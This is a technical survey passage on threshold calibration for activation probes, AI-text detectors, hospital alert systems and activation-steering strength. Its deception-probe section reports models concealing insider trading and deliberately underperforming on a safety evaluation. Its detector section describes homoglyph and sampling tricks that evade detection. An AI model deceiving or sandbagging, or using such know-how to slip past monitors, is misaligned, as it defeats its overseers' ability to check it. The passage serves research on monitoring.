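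### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations, such as requests for medical or financial advice, that could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included doctors' reports, social media posts and conversations with software tools.

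The researchers looked at the errors on individual datasets and found different causes:

- On Mental Health, a set of social media posts, the probes raised false alarms on very short remarks without context and on long posts that mixed despair with polite or hopeful phrases.
- On ToolACE, where a model uses software tools, they missed cases in which the setting creates the risk. Looking up a share price is routine in general but can be high-stakes for a trading company.
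- Anthropic HH-RLHF and Aya Redteaming include hate speech, psychological harm and cultural references that the training texts hardly covered. The AUC was still 0.95 on the first and 0.90 on the second.

These explanations come from reading examples after the fact, and elsewhere McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why the probes did worse on Mental Health than nearly all the language models they tested. A single word can also cause a probe to misclassify an input. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

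Text length doesn't explain the results well. The doctors' reports average 785 tokens, eight times as many as the synthetic texts, yet they were the only dataset on which the TPR at a 1% FPR was not low. All the datasets are far shorter than the inputs in the Gemini study, though. Some of the loss on Aya Redteaming may be due to unclear labels. Two human annotators agreed on only 58% of a small sample, compared with 78% over all the datasets. However, the researchers removed every conversation that GPT-4o labeled ambiguous, so the rest are easier to rank than real traffic.

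The fall in AUC shows that ranking got worse. The study doesn't show how a frozen threshold would have performed, because its figure of 43% TPR at 1% FPR uses a cutoff found on the test data. Its calibration curves suggest that a cutoff of 0.5 would miss cases that a lower one would catch, because the probes mostly rated conversations as less risky than GPT-4o did.

Because of this poor calibration, McKenzie and colleagues centered their cascade on the median score instead of 0.5 and passed the conversations that scored nearest the median to a larger model. This works when half the conversations are high-stakes, as in their balanced datasets. In ordinary traffic, few conversations are high-stakes, so the median conversation is harmless and the doubtful cases score far above it. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend the scheme for deployment.

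Taking a probe trained on synthetic texts and training it further on labelled examples from the target dataset improved the ranking itself, even with as few as 32 examples. With up to 256, the probes outperformed the best instructed language model, and training on synthetic texts first still worked better than training on the new examples alone. The experiment covered only the four datasets with examples to spare, so it left out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming.

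### Probes for deception

Probes can also monitor the model's own answers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained a probe on simple factual statements that the model processed after being told to be either honest or deceptive. The AUC was above 0.96 in tests such as those where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The researchers chose the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on chat data unrelated to deception.

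This choice is practical because ordinary chat is plentiful and an operator can set the threshold without any examples of lies. But the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to that kind of chat. The rate could be higher on honest answers given in a tense or fictional situation, where a deception probe seems most likely to make mistakes. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues (2025) found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

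Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, using the original instructions. They tested it on ten datasets, some from the original study and others from Liars' Bench, a later collection of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest value came from a dataset in which the model plays roles that pressure it to lie about facts it can otherwise state correctly. In one example, the probe flagged an honest answer the model gave to an awkward question about Boeing's software while playing a spokesperson for the aircraft maker, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

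An AUC of 0.374 means that honest answers tended to score above lies, so no threshold could have made the probe useful there. The activations did contain usable information, because probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These scores may overstate how well a probe can recognize deception, since honest and deceptive examples often come from different instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that a probe can then learn the style an instruction produces, much as Fomin's probes could learn to recognize a dataset.

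The definition of a lie also differs between datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part of Liars' Bench, where a lie is a wrong answer that the model gives when instructed to deceive, about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes another part, where developers trained a model to know a user's gender and keep it secret, and a lie is a denial that it knows. An operator may not want to flag a model for keeping a secret as instructed.

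Natarajan and colleagues therefore tried probes trained with other instructions, many aimed at a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers used the test results to choose, so part of this gain is due to chance. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the specialization is partly real. Even the best probe had an AUC of only 0.697 on the dataset that includes the Boeing example.

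The original probe did well on the dataset where the model had explicit instructions to convince the user of something false, with an AUC of 0.984. The study reports only AUCs, so it is unknown whether the probe's threshold would also have held there. If all the scores in that dataset, for honest and deceptive answers alike, were higher than those in ordinary chat, a threshold set on chat could flag many honest answers despite the high AUC.

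## What do detectors of machine-written text and hospital alert systems show?

Text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Hospital alert systems score patients and warn staff when a score passes a cutoff. In both fields, independent researchers have tested thresholds on data the developers didn't choose. For a text detector, a false positive is a human-written text it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts it flags.

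### The same cutoff on twelve detectors

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran 12 detectors on about 15,000 human documents and more than six million machine-written ones. The 11 language models that generated the machine-written texts are now old, but the false positive rate (FPR) depends only on the human texts, so that part of the benchmark is less outdated.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars and GPTZero to 99.3% for GLTR. Much of this range arises because the detectors score texts on different scales. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, and GLTR uses the likelihood of each word. Neither score is a probability, so 0.5 has no special meaning for either detector. Raising GLTR's cutoff to 0.95 cut its false positive rate to 0.05%. But for a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers, raising the cutoff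 from 0.5 to 0.95 only reduced the share of human texts flagged from 15.8% to 10.4%.

The right cutoff also depended on the kind of text. RADAR, another trained classifier, flagged 5% of human-written texts at a cutoff of 0.016 for recipes, 0.022 for news and 0.997 for movie reviews. At those cutoffs, it caught 88% of machine-written news but only 14% of machine-written reviews. A new threshold could therefore limit RADAR's false alarms on reviews, but the detector still wouldn't be useful for them.

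Dugan and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys an open-source detector of this kind should first calibrate it on human text from the target domain. This is practical because it requires no machine-written examples. However, their accuracy figures don't test this advice, since they chose each cutoff on the same human texts they used to report the false positive rate.

### Eight frozen thresholds on two new corpora

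Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, did test frozen thresholds. They set a threshold for each of eight detectors using 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts from the GEN corpus, allowing an FPR of at most 5%. They then applied the thresholds, without changing them, to new GEN texts and to the English parts of two other corpora, DetectRL-X and HART. The table shows five of the eight detectors. Its last column gives the TPR on DetectRL-X when each threshold is reset to hold the FPR there to 5%.

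| Detector | FPR, GEN | FPR, HART | FPR, DetectRL-X | TPR, DetectRL-X | TPR, DetectRL-X, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| TempTest | 5.1% | 9.9% | 23.3% | 53.8% | 21.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9% | 3.7% | 24.9% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| Binoculars | 3.8% | 6.6% | 30.2% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| CPD | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 70.4% | 65.6% |

On new GEN texts, the eight FPRs ranged from 3.5% to 5.4%, roughly the spread expected from sampling error with 2,000 texts in each set. They ranged from 2.8% to 9.9% on HART and from 3.9% to 30.2% on DetectRL-X, where five of the eight exceeded 20%. Meeting the target on one outside corpus was therefore poor evidence that a detector would meet it on another. For example, Fast-DetectGPT stayed under its target on HART but exceeded it by 20 points on DetectRL-X.

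A new cutoff would bring Binoculars back to a 5% FPR on DetectRL-X, but its TPR would fall from 57% to 9%. Most of its apparent success there came from flagging too much text of every kind. The log-likelihood detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, had the lowest FPR on DetectRL-X, but its AUC of 0.56 was barely better than chance.

CPD, the detector that transferred best, is Tang and colleagues' own. It measures how much each token's predicted probability rises when the language model is given all the earlier text instead of only the previous token, then subtracts the rise expected under the model's own predictions. An ablation suggests that the threshold held up because CPD divides the sum of these differences by the square root of the number of tokens. With this scaling, the frozen threshold gave an FPR of 6.5% on DetectRL-X, compared with 11.9% when the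 researchers averaged the differences instead. An average varies less in long texts than in short ones, and dividing by the square root largely removes that dependence on length.

Even CPD's threshold did not carry over to every language. Across the eight languages of DetectRL-X, its FPR ranged from 4.6% in Chinese to 11.8% in Spanish. In Arabic, it flagged 11.3% of human texts and only 22.6% of machine-written ones, so a stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but detect few machine-written texts.

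### Why short texts can push the error either way

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied how passage length affects detectors. They cut human-written and machine-written passages to between 10 and 200 tokens and set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens.

Suppose that a score is the average of one number per token, and that human texts have the same mean score at every length. Averages of fewer tokens vary more, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n for n tokens. A cutoff that is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean at 200 tokens is therefore closer to the mean, in standard deviations, at shorter lengths. The FPR becomes

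FPR at n tokens = 1 − Φ(1.645 × √(n/200))

At 10 tokens this gives 36%. Binoculars had an almost constant human mean, and its measured FPR was 29.4%.

The log-likelihood detector erred in the opposite direction, with an FPR of 1.0% at 10 tokens. The first few words of a passage are hard to predict because they have little context, so short human texts had much lower scores, with a mean of −5.48 at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200. The standard deviation was also larger at 10 tokens (1.37, compared with 0.42 at 200), but not by enough to offset the lower mean. The cutoff at 200 tokens is about −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42, or −2.77. That is two standard deviations above the mean for 10 tokens, which predicts an FPR of about 2.5%.

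Janga and Zhan then set a separate cutoff for each length, using about 1,500 human passages for most lengths. Across 300 random splits, the average FPR was between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three detectors at all six lengths. In any one split, the FPR was typically within about 1.7 percentage points of the target. The table shows the FPR under the 200-token cutoff and the TPR under separate cutoffs, both from a single split.

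| Tokens | Binoculars: FPR, 200-token cutoff | Binoculars: TPR, own cutoff | Log-likelihood: FPR, 200-token cutoff | Log-likelihood: TPR, own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 36.3% |

Separate cutoffs corrected the false positive rate, but the detectors then caught few short machine-written texts. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged a smaller share of machine-written texts than of human ones. Janga and Zhan report detection rates before recalibration only for simulated scores, with a false positive target of 1%. At 10 simulated tokens, separate calibration reduced the false positive rate from 29.5% to 1.0% and the true positive rate from 52.5% to 4.3%. The true positive rate had been higher because the original cutoff was too loose.

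They propose that a detector should give no verdict at text lengths where it can't catch a minimum share of machine-written text. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, assuming that the averages measured at 200 tokens stay the same in longer texts.

Their samples of different lengths also differed in subject. News made up a third of the human passages at most lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of the news articles were that long. Some of the FPR attributed to length may therefore come from the change of subject. This could help explain why Binoculars had an FPR of 19.1% at 100 tokens, where the formula predicts 12%.

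Even after calibration by length, the false positive rate depended on the kind of text. With a single cutoff for all 50-token passages, the log-likelihood detector flagged 5% of human-written passages on average, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. An operator can easily apply a separate threshold for each length, as with the Gemini probes. Applying one for each kind of text is harder, because the operator would need to identify the kind and have enough human-written examples of each.

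### Disaster posts that recalibration could not rescue

Rescue services sometimes use social media posts to find people who need help, and fake posts could send them to the wrong place. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested whether detectors could recognise such posts. Their test set has 12,000 short texts about nine disasters. Each human post comes with a lightly proofread version and two machine-written posts with the same facts. They set the detectors' thresholds on 6,000 texts about 42 other disasters.

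OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of machine-written posts and 37.8% of human-written ones at its default cutoff of 0.5. At the new cutoff, set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR), it flagged 10.4% of machine-written posts and 6.7% of human-written ones. Recalibration brought the FPR close to its target, but the detector still had little value because its AUC was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

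The other 14 detectors had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. With cutoffs calibrated for a 5% false positive rate, none of them caught more than 3.6% of machine-written posts. Choosing cutoffs by the Youden index produced some extreme results, such as one version of Fast-DetectGPT that caught 83.5% of machine-written posts but also flagged 88.3% of human ones. When a score carries almost no information about whether a post is machine-written, the index is nearly the same at every cutoff, so its maximum can fall almost anywhere by chance.

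Zhou and Zhan then trained a new final layer for OSM-Det on disaster posts, which changed how the detector ranked posts as well as the cutoff. The AUC rose to 0.82, and at a threshold set on posts about other disasters, the detector caught 28.1% of machine-written posts with an FPR of 1.7%. But a simple classifier using only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and web links, had an AUC of 0.78 at separating original human posts from factual machine-written ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed several of these cues from the texts, the retrained detector's AUC on the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Much of the improvement therefore came from cues created by the way they built the dataset, similar to the shortcuts Fomin found in prompt-attack benchmarks.

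The benchmark is a hard test. Its machine-written texts all come from one language model trained to imitate disaster posts. In 7% of cases, the factual machine-written post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector could classify both correctly, but these duplicates are too few to explain AUCs near 0.5. The benchmark's posts are also short, but real disaster posts are just as short.

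### Measuring false alarms on text from before chatbots

Few web pages from before 2022 contain text by language models, so nearly every page a detector flags from that period is a false positive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used such pages to estimate the false positive rates of two detectors separately for different languages, text lengths, types of web domain and levels of prominence on the web.

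The detector Open Pangram raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on .com sites. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of machine-written text in a multilingual benchmark, so the researchers used it only for English pages. They combined these error rates in a statistical model that works on the same principle as the earlier formula for estimating prevalence from the share of inputs a filter flags. The model also lets the error rates change after 2022, because human writing and the mix of pages may have changed.

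They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate was 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for government pages. If a detector catches most AI text, underestimating its false positive rate by one percentage point would raise either estimate by about one point. That is a small error for .com pages but about a sixth of the figure for government pages.

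### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose medical records software many American hospitals use, sells a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

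The model raised an alert in 18% of stays. It identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

A different threshold couldn't have closed that gap, because the model mainly failed at ranking patients. If scores for patients with and without sepsis were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.63 would give a TPR of about 32% at the measured FPR of 17%, close to the actual result. On the same assumption, catching 80% of cases would mean raising an alert for about 65% of patients without sepsis. With the AUC that Epic reported, the model would have caught 52% to 66% of cases at an FPR of 17%.

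One likely reason is that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors had already noticed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers also excluded scores recorded after doctors had begun to test for or treat the condition. An order for antibiotics can help a model predict a diagnosis of sepsis, but an alert that comes after the order is too late to be much use.

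Epic later revised the model. The health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the labels and how the model ranks patients, which a new alert threshold would not have changed. The 2021 results describe the older version and shouldn't be used to judge the new one.

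The number of alerts can also change when the patients change, even if the software stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because the remaining patients were probably sicker. An alert count can show that something has changed, but diagnoses are needed to tell whether the FPR has risen.

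### A software upgrade that tripled the recall rate

In breast cancer screening, a new threshold has reduced much larger errors. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI system on scans from a regional screening programme in the United Kingdom. With the threshold specified in advance, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the programme itself recalled about 5%. A threshold calibrated on local scans reduced the system's rate to 13.0%.

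During the study period, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI system's recall rate, although the AI had not changed. The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the system would have recalled 277 (91.4%) of the 303 women whose cancers the programme had found. The scores evidently still separated most of these cancers from healthy scans, so threshold shift accounted for much of the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar shift between scanners from different manufacturers.

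For a safety filter, the closest equivalent to the machine upgrade is a change earlier in the pipeline, such as a new way of extracting text from uploaded files. Such a change can shift every score even if the filter and its users stay the same. An operator who records the version of each component can at least see when to recheck the threshold.

### Where the comparison with safety filters breaks down

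The clinical studies measure how thresholds fail when data change for reasons unrelated to the threshold, since patients don't change their symptoms to avoid an alert. They provide little evidence about how long a chatbot filter's TPR will last once people try to evade it, because people can reword a request until it passes.

Text detectors are a closer comparison, because a student or spammer may try to avoid detection. Dugan and colleagues tested 11 simple alterations that require no knowledge of the detector. One of them, replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, reduced the share of machine-written texts caught by the commercial detector Originality from 85.0% to 9.3% at an FPR of 5%, but GPTZero's share only fell from 66.5% to 66.2%. Changing how a language model generates text can be as effective at avoiding detection. Binoculars caught every news article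 that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of the articles that Mistral, another language model, wrote using random word choice and a penalty for repetition.

Neither change affects the human texts, so the FPR stays the same and does not reflect the missed texts. Real attackers can also try many versions of a request and see which ones work, which these tests did not allow.

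Prevalence also differs. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays in the first Michigan study, and 12% of the sepsis alerts were correct. If a safety filter had the same error rates and one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Hospitals also usually learn who had sepsis, because staff continue to treat and test patients who triggered no alert, whereas a chatbot operator may never find out which of the prompts that passed the filter were harmful.

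## Why can a stronger intervention have less effect?

Lowering a classifier's threshold can only add flags, so on the same data, the false positive rate at any threshold between two measured ones must lie between their two rates. By contrast, as engineers add more of a steering vector to a model's activations, the effect they want can grow, peak and then shrink. This non-monotone response can come from the way language models turn scores into probabilities, from damage to the text, or from the way researchers measure the effect.

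### Tokens compete for probability

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose steering changes every logit along a straight line, so that token k has the logit a_k + s_k α, where a_k is its starting value and s_k its slope. Its probability is

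p_k = e^(a_k + s_k α) / Σ_j e^(a_j + s_j α)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to α gives

d(log p_k)/dα = s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j

The last term is the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its slope is above this average and loses probability once its slope is below it. The average rises as steering gets stronger, because steering moves probability towards the tokens with the highest slopes. (It rises at a rate equal to the variance of the slopes, which can't be negative.) A token with a middling slope can therefore start above the average and end up below it, so that its probability rises and then falls.

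The table shows this for three tokens with slopes of 0, 1 and 2 and starting logits of 2, 1 and −1.

| Strength | Token A (slope 0) | Token B (slope 1) | Token C (slope 2) | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 1.27 |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 71% | 1.67 |

Token B's logit rises by 1 for each unit of strength. Its probability peaks at a strength of 1.5, where the average slope reaches 1, and then falls because token C's logit is rising faster. As strength increases, the token with the highest slope always becomes more likely and the one with the lowest always becomes less likely. Every other token's probability has exactly one peak. If that peak is at a negative strength, positive steering only makes the token less likely.

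### From tokens to concepts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives this formula for a simplified language model and shows where the slopes come from. It assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. It also assumes that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The model computes the logits from the steered activation with no layers in between, so the logits are exactly linear in α.

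The steering vector is a difference between two averages, so a token's slope is its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept minus its average after contexts that don't. A word with a probability of 8% in texts about the concept and 1% elsewhere has a slope of ln 8, or about 2.1, while a word with probabilities of 2% and 1% has a slope of only 0.7. Strong steering therefore favours the words most specific to the concept over ordinary words that would also fit, and in the limit only the words with the highest slope remain.

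The total probability P of the target concept's tokens behaves more simply than the probabilities of the individual tokens. Its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), change at a rate equal to the average slope inside the concept minus the average slope outside it. Under the paper's assumptions, target tokens have positive slopes and all others have slopes of zero or below, so P always rises. If the difference between the two averages were constant, P would follow the standard S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Because the difference varies, the actual curve is a stretched version of this one. If tokens B and C both belong to the target concept, their combined probability in the table rises from 29% to 58%, 73%, 84% and 96%, although B's probability declines after 1.5.

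The probability of other concepts can rise and then fall as the strength increases. Only the differences between slopes matter, so slopes of −1, 0 and 1 would produce the same table. Token B could then stand for a neutral concept, and steering from sadness towards joy might at first mainly produce text about something else. According to the theorem, the probability of a concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest slopes goes to zero at both extremes of strength, although the paper's prose describes it as returning to its unsteered value. A concept whose slopes are all below those of the remaining tokens becomes steadily less likely as the strength increases.

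### The cost to general performance

The same paper measures general performance by cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. For small α, the loss increases by about

½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of the slopes, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, and small steps away from a minimum cost little. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The probability of the target concept grows roughly in proportion to α at first, so gentle steering is a much better bargain than strong steering.

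Real language models rescale activations to a standard size before computing the logits, a step the simplified model leaves out. Once αv is far larger than the original activation, increasing α further hardly changes the rescaled result. The output then depends on the steering vector, not the prompt, so the loss levels off at a high value. A token with a middling slope may also settle at a fixed probability instead of falling to zero.

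The method used to apply a steering vector also affects how coherent the text remains. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on the language model Qwen3.6-27B. Under uniform steering, cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients as the text became less coherent. The other two methods shift activations in a more controlled way, and when the aim was compassion, their cross-entropy fell as the coefficient rose.

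### Tests on eleven language models

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* tested its predictions on eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. For each combination, it tracked the eight tokens most likely at a strength of 200. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the slope formula predicts. The fit was poorer for steering at early layers. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at high strengths.

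To measure the target concept, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each answer expressed the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped. They were cleaner for joy than for lying, and sometimes the steered model produced mostly punctuation over part of the range of strengths.

One departure from the S shape was a measurement error. When the researchers steered the small model Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed much of this early rise.

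A measure can also miss an effect that is still there. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 models began to insert Chinese words with the intended emotional meaning at strengths of 0.03 and above, six times its suggested starting strength. A score that counted only English emotion words could then fall even if the text were just as emotional.

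### An inverted U across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025) found in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that stronger steering often weakened the target behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, pirate speech, punctuation habits and impressions of people such as Marie Curie. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

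As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores rose and then fell, peaking at low to moderate values. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with a prompt describing the persona.

This result and the S-shaped curves could describe the same change in the text, despite their apparent contradiction, because the two studies gave their judges different criteria. In the tests on eleven models, the judge gave a positive verdict if the answer contained any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge scored how much the answer displayed the trait, using a separate rubric for each trait. An answer that repeats "joyful" fifty times would pass the first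 test but probably score poorly on the second.

The evidence for the inverted U comes from one model, steered at one layer. The study is also unclear about which behaviours respond best. It reports the highest peaks in the coefficient tests among personas and style cues, but a later comparison gives personality traits an average score of 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

The best coefficient also depended on how many examples went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low coefficients, while those built from more kept improving at higher ones. Bas and Novak attribute this to reduced noise, which lets the model tolerate a stronger push. They also report that the raw difference between the two averages shrinks as examples are added, so part of the reason may be that the same coefficient produces a smaller push. Either way, an engineer who rebuilds a vector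 with more data should tune its strength again.

### A peak made of two steady trends

An inverted U can appear even if no individual measure peaks. Suppose that an answer is useful only if it shows the trait and is coherent, and that these two properties are independent at each strength.

| Strength | Shows the trait | Coherent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 95% | 29% |
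| 2 | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 5 | 95% | 10% | 10% |

As the intervention gets stronger, the trait becomes steadily more common and coherence steadily rarer, but the product of their rates peaks at strength 2. For small steps, the product rises as long as the trait's percentage gain exceeds coherence's percentage loss. The peak falls inside the tested range because few answers show the trait at the lowest strength and few are coherent at the highest. If coherence had barely fallen over that range, the product would have kept rising.

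The peak's position depends on how the score combines the two measures. Multiplying the trait by the square root of coherence, which penalises incoherence less, would move the best tested strength from 2 to 3. Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method intended to make answers more truthful, also produces an inverted U.

Self-correction may peak for a similar reason. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied cases in which a steered Llama 3.3 70B interrupted its answer and produced a better one. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and strong steering produces gibberish from which the model can't recover. Successful self-correction was most common at intermediate strengths, but even there it occurred in only roughly two of about 226 responses (1.0%), so the exact position of the peak is very uncertain.

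### Tool choice: a rise without a fall

Some effects rise with intervention strength and stay high. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models' choice between software tools, such as a weather service or a calculator. Each steering vector pointed from the average activation for requests that need one tool to the average for requests that need another. The table gives the share of 20 tool pairs for which the model switched to the intended tool.

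| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0% | 20% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 30% | 45% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base version | 5% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 75% | 65% |

All eight models with at least 4 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions reached 100% at a strength of 1 and stayed there. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which lacks that training, peaked at 80% and then fell to 65%, but this drop is only three pairs out of 20 and could be due to chance. The perfect scores come from an easier test than the study's main experiment, in which the same eight models switched 56–78% of pairs at a strength of 0.7.

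Several features of the experiment make a decline less likely. Wu and colleagues changed the activations only once, at the last token of the prompt, so damage couldn't build up as the model wrote its answer. The vector also points towards one tool, so the first token of that tool's name probably has one of the highest slopes, and the probability of the token with the highest slope never declines. Finally, the score counts only the name of the tool, so the table wouldn't show whether stronger steering had spoiled the rest of the call. An engineer choosing between strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would need another measure, such as whether the call contains the right details.

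As the strength increased for a single request, the activation moved smoothly towards the new tool, but the model's call changed all at once. The model wrote the most likely token, so the call changed only when the new tool's name became more likely than the old one. The strength at which this happened varied with the model and the pair of tools. The rising percentages in the table are the share of pairs that had passed their switching points.

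Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, saw similar steps when they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards extraversion and asked it to choose five of ten statements about itself. With their most reliable vector, the share of extraverted statements it chose never fell as the strength increased, but it rose in jumps at unevenly spaced strengths. Above a strength of 0.4, the output became gibberish. When the prompt already described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried.

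### Which strengths to test

Engineers who test only widely spaced strengths can miss a peak. In the three-token example, token B has a probability of 26% at strengths of both 0 and 3. Someone who tested only those two strengths would conclude that steering doesn't affect token B, and would miss its rise to 45% in between.

The spacing should be no wider than the range of strengths that work well. If that range has width w and the grid has a wider spacing h, a grid placed at random misses it with probability

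1 − w/h

If the useful range of strengths is 0.8 wide and the tested strengths are 2 apart, there is a 60% chance that none of them falls within it. A common shortcut is to test a coarse grid first and then more strengths around the best result, but this works only if the coarse grid shows some sign of the peak.

Results at two tested strengths limit the effect between them only if there is also a limit on how fast the effect can change. In the slope formula, a token's probability can change per unit of strength by at most a quarter of the largest gap between its slope and another token's. For token B that gap is 1, so its probability can change by at most 25 percentage points per unit. The equal results at 0 and 3 would then allow a peak of up to 63% between them, while the equal results at 1 and 2 allow at most 55%. Engineers don't know the slopes in a real model, so they can't calculate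 such a limit in advance. For the same reason, a statistical method whose error-rate guarantee assumes that errors change in only one direction may not be valid for steering strength.

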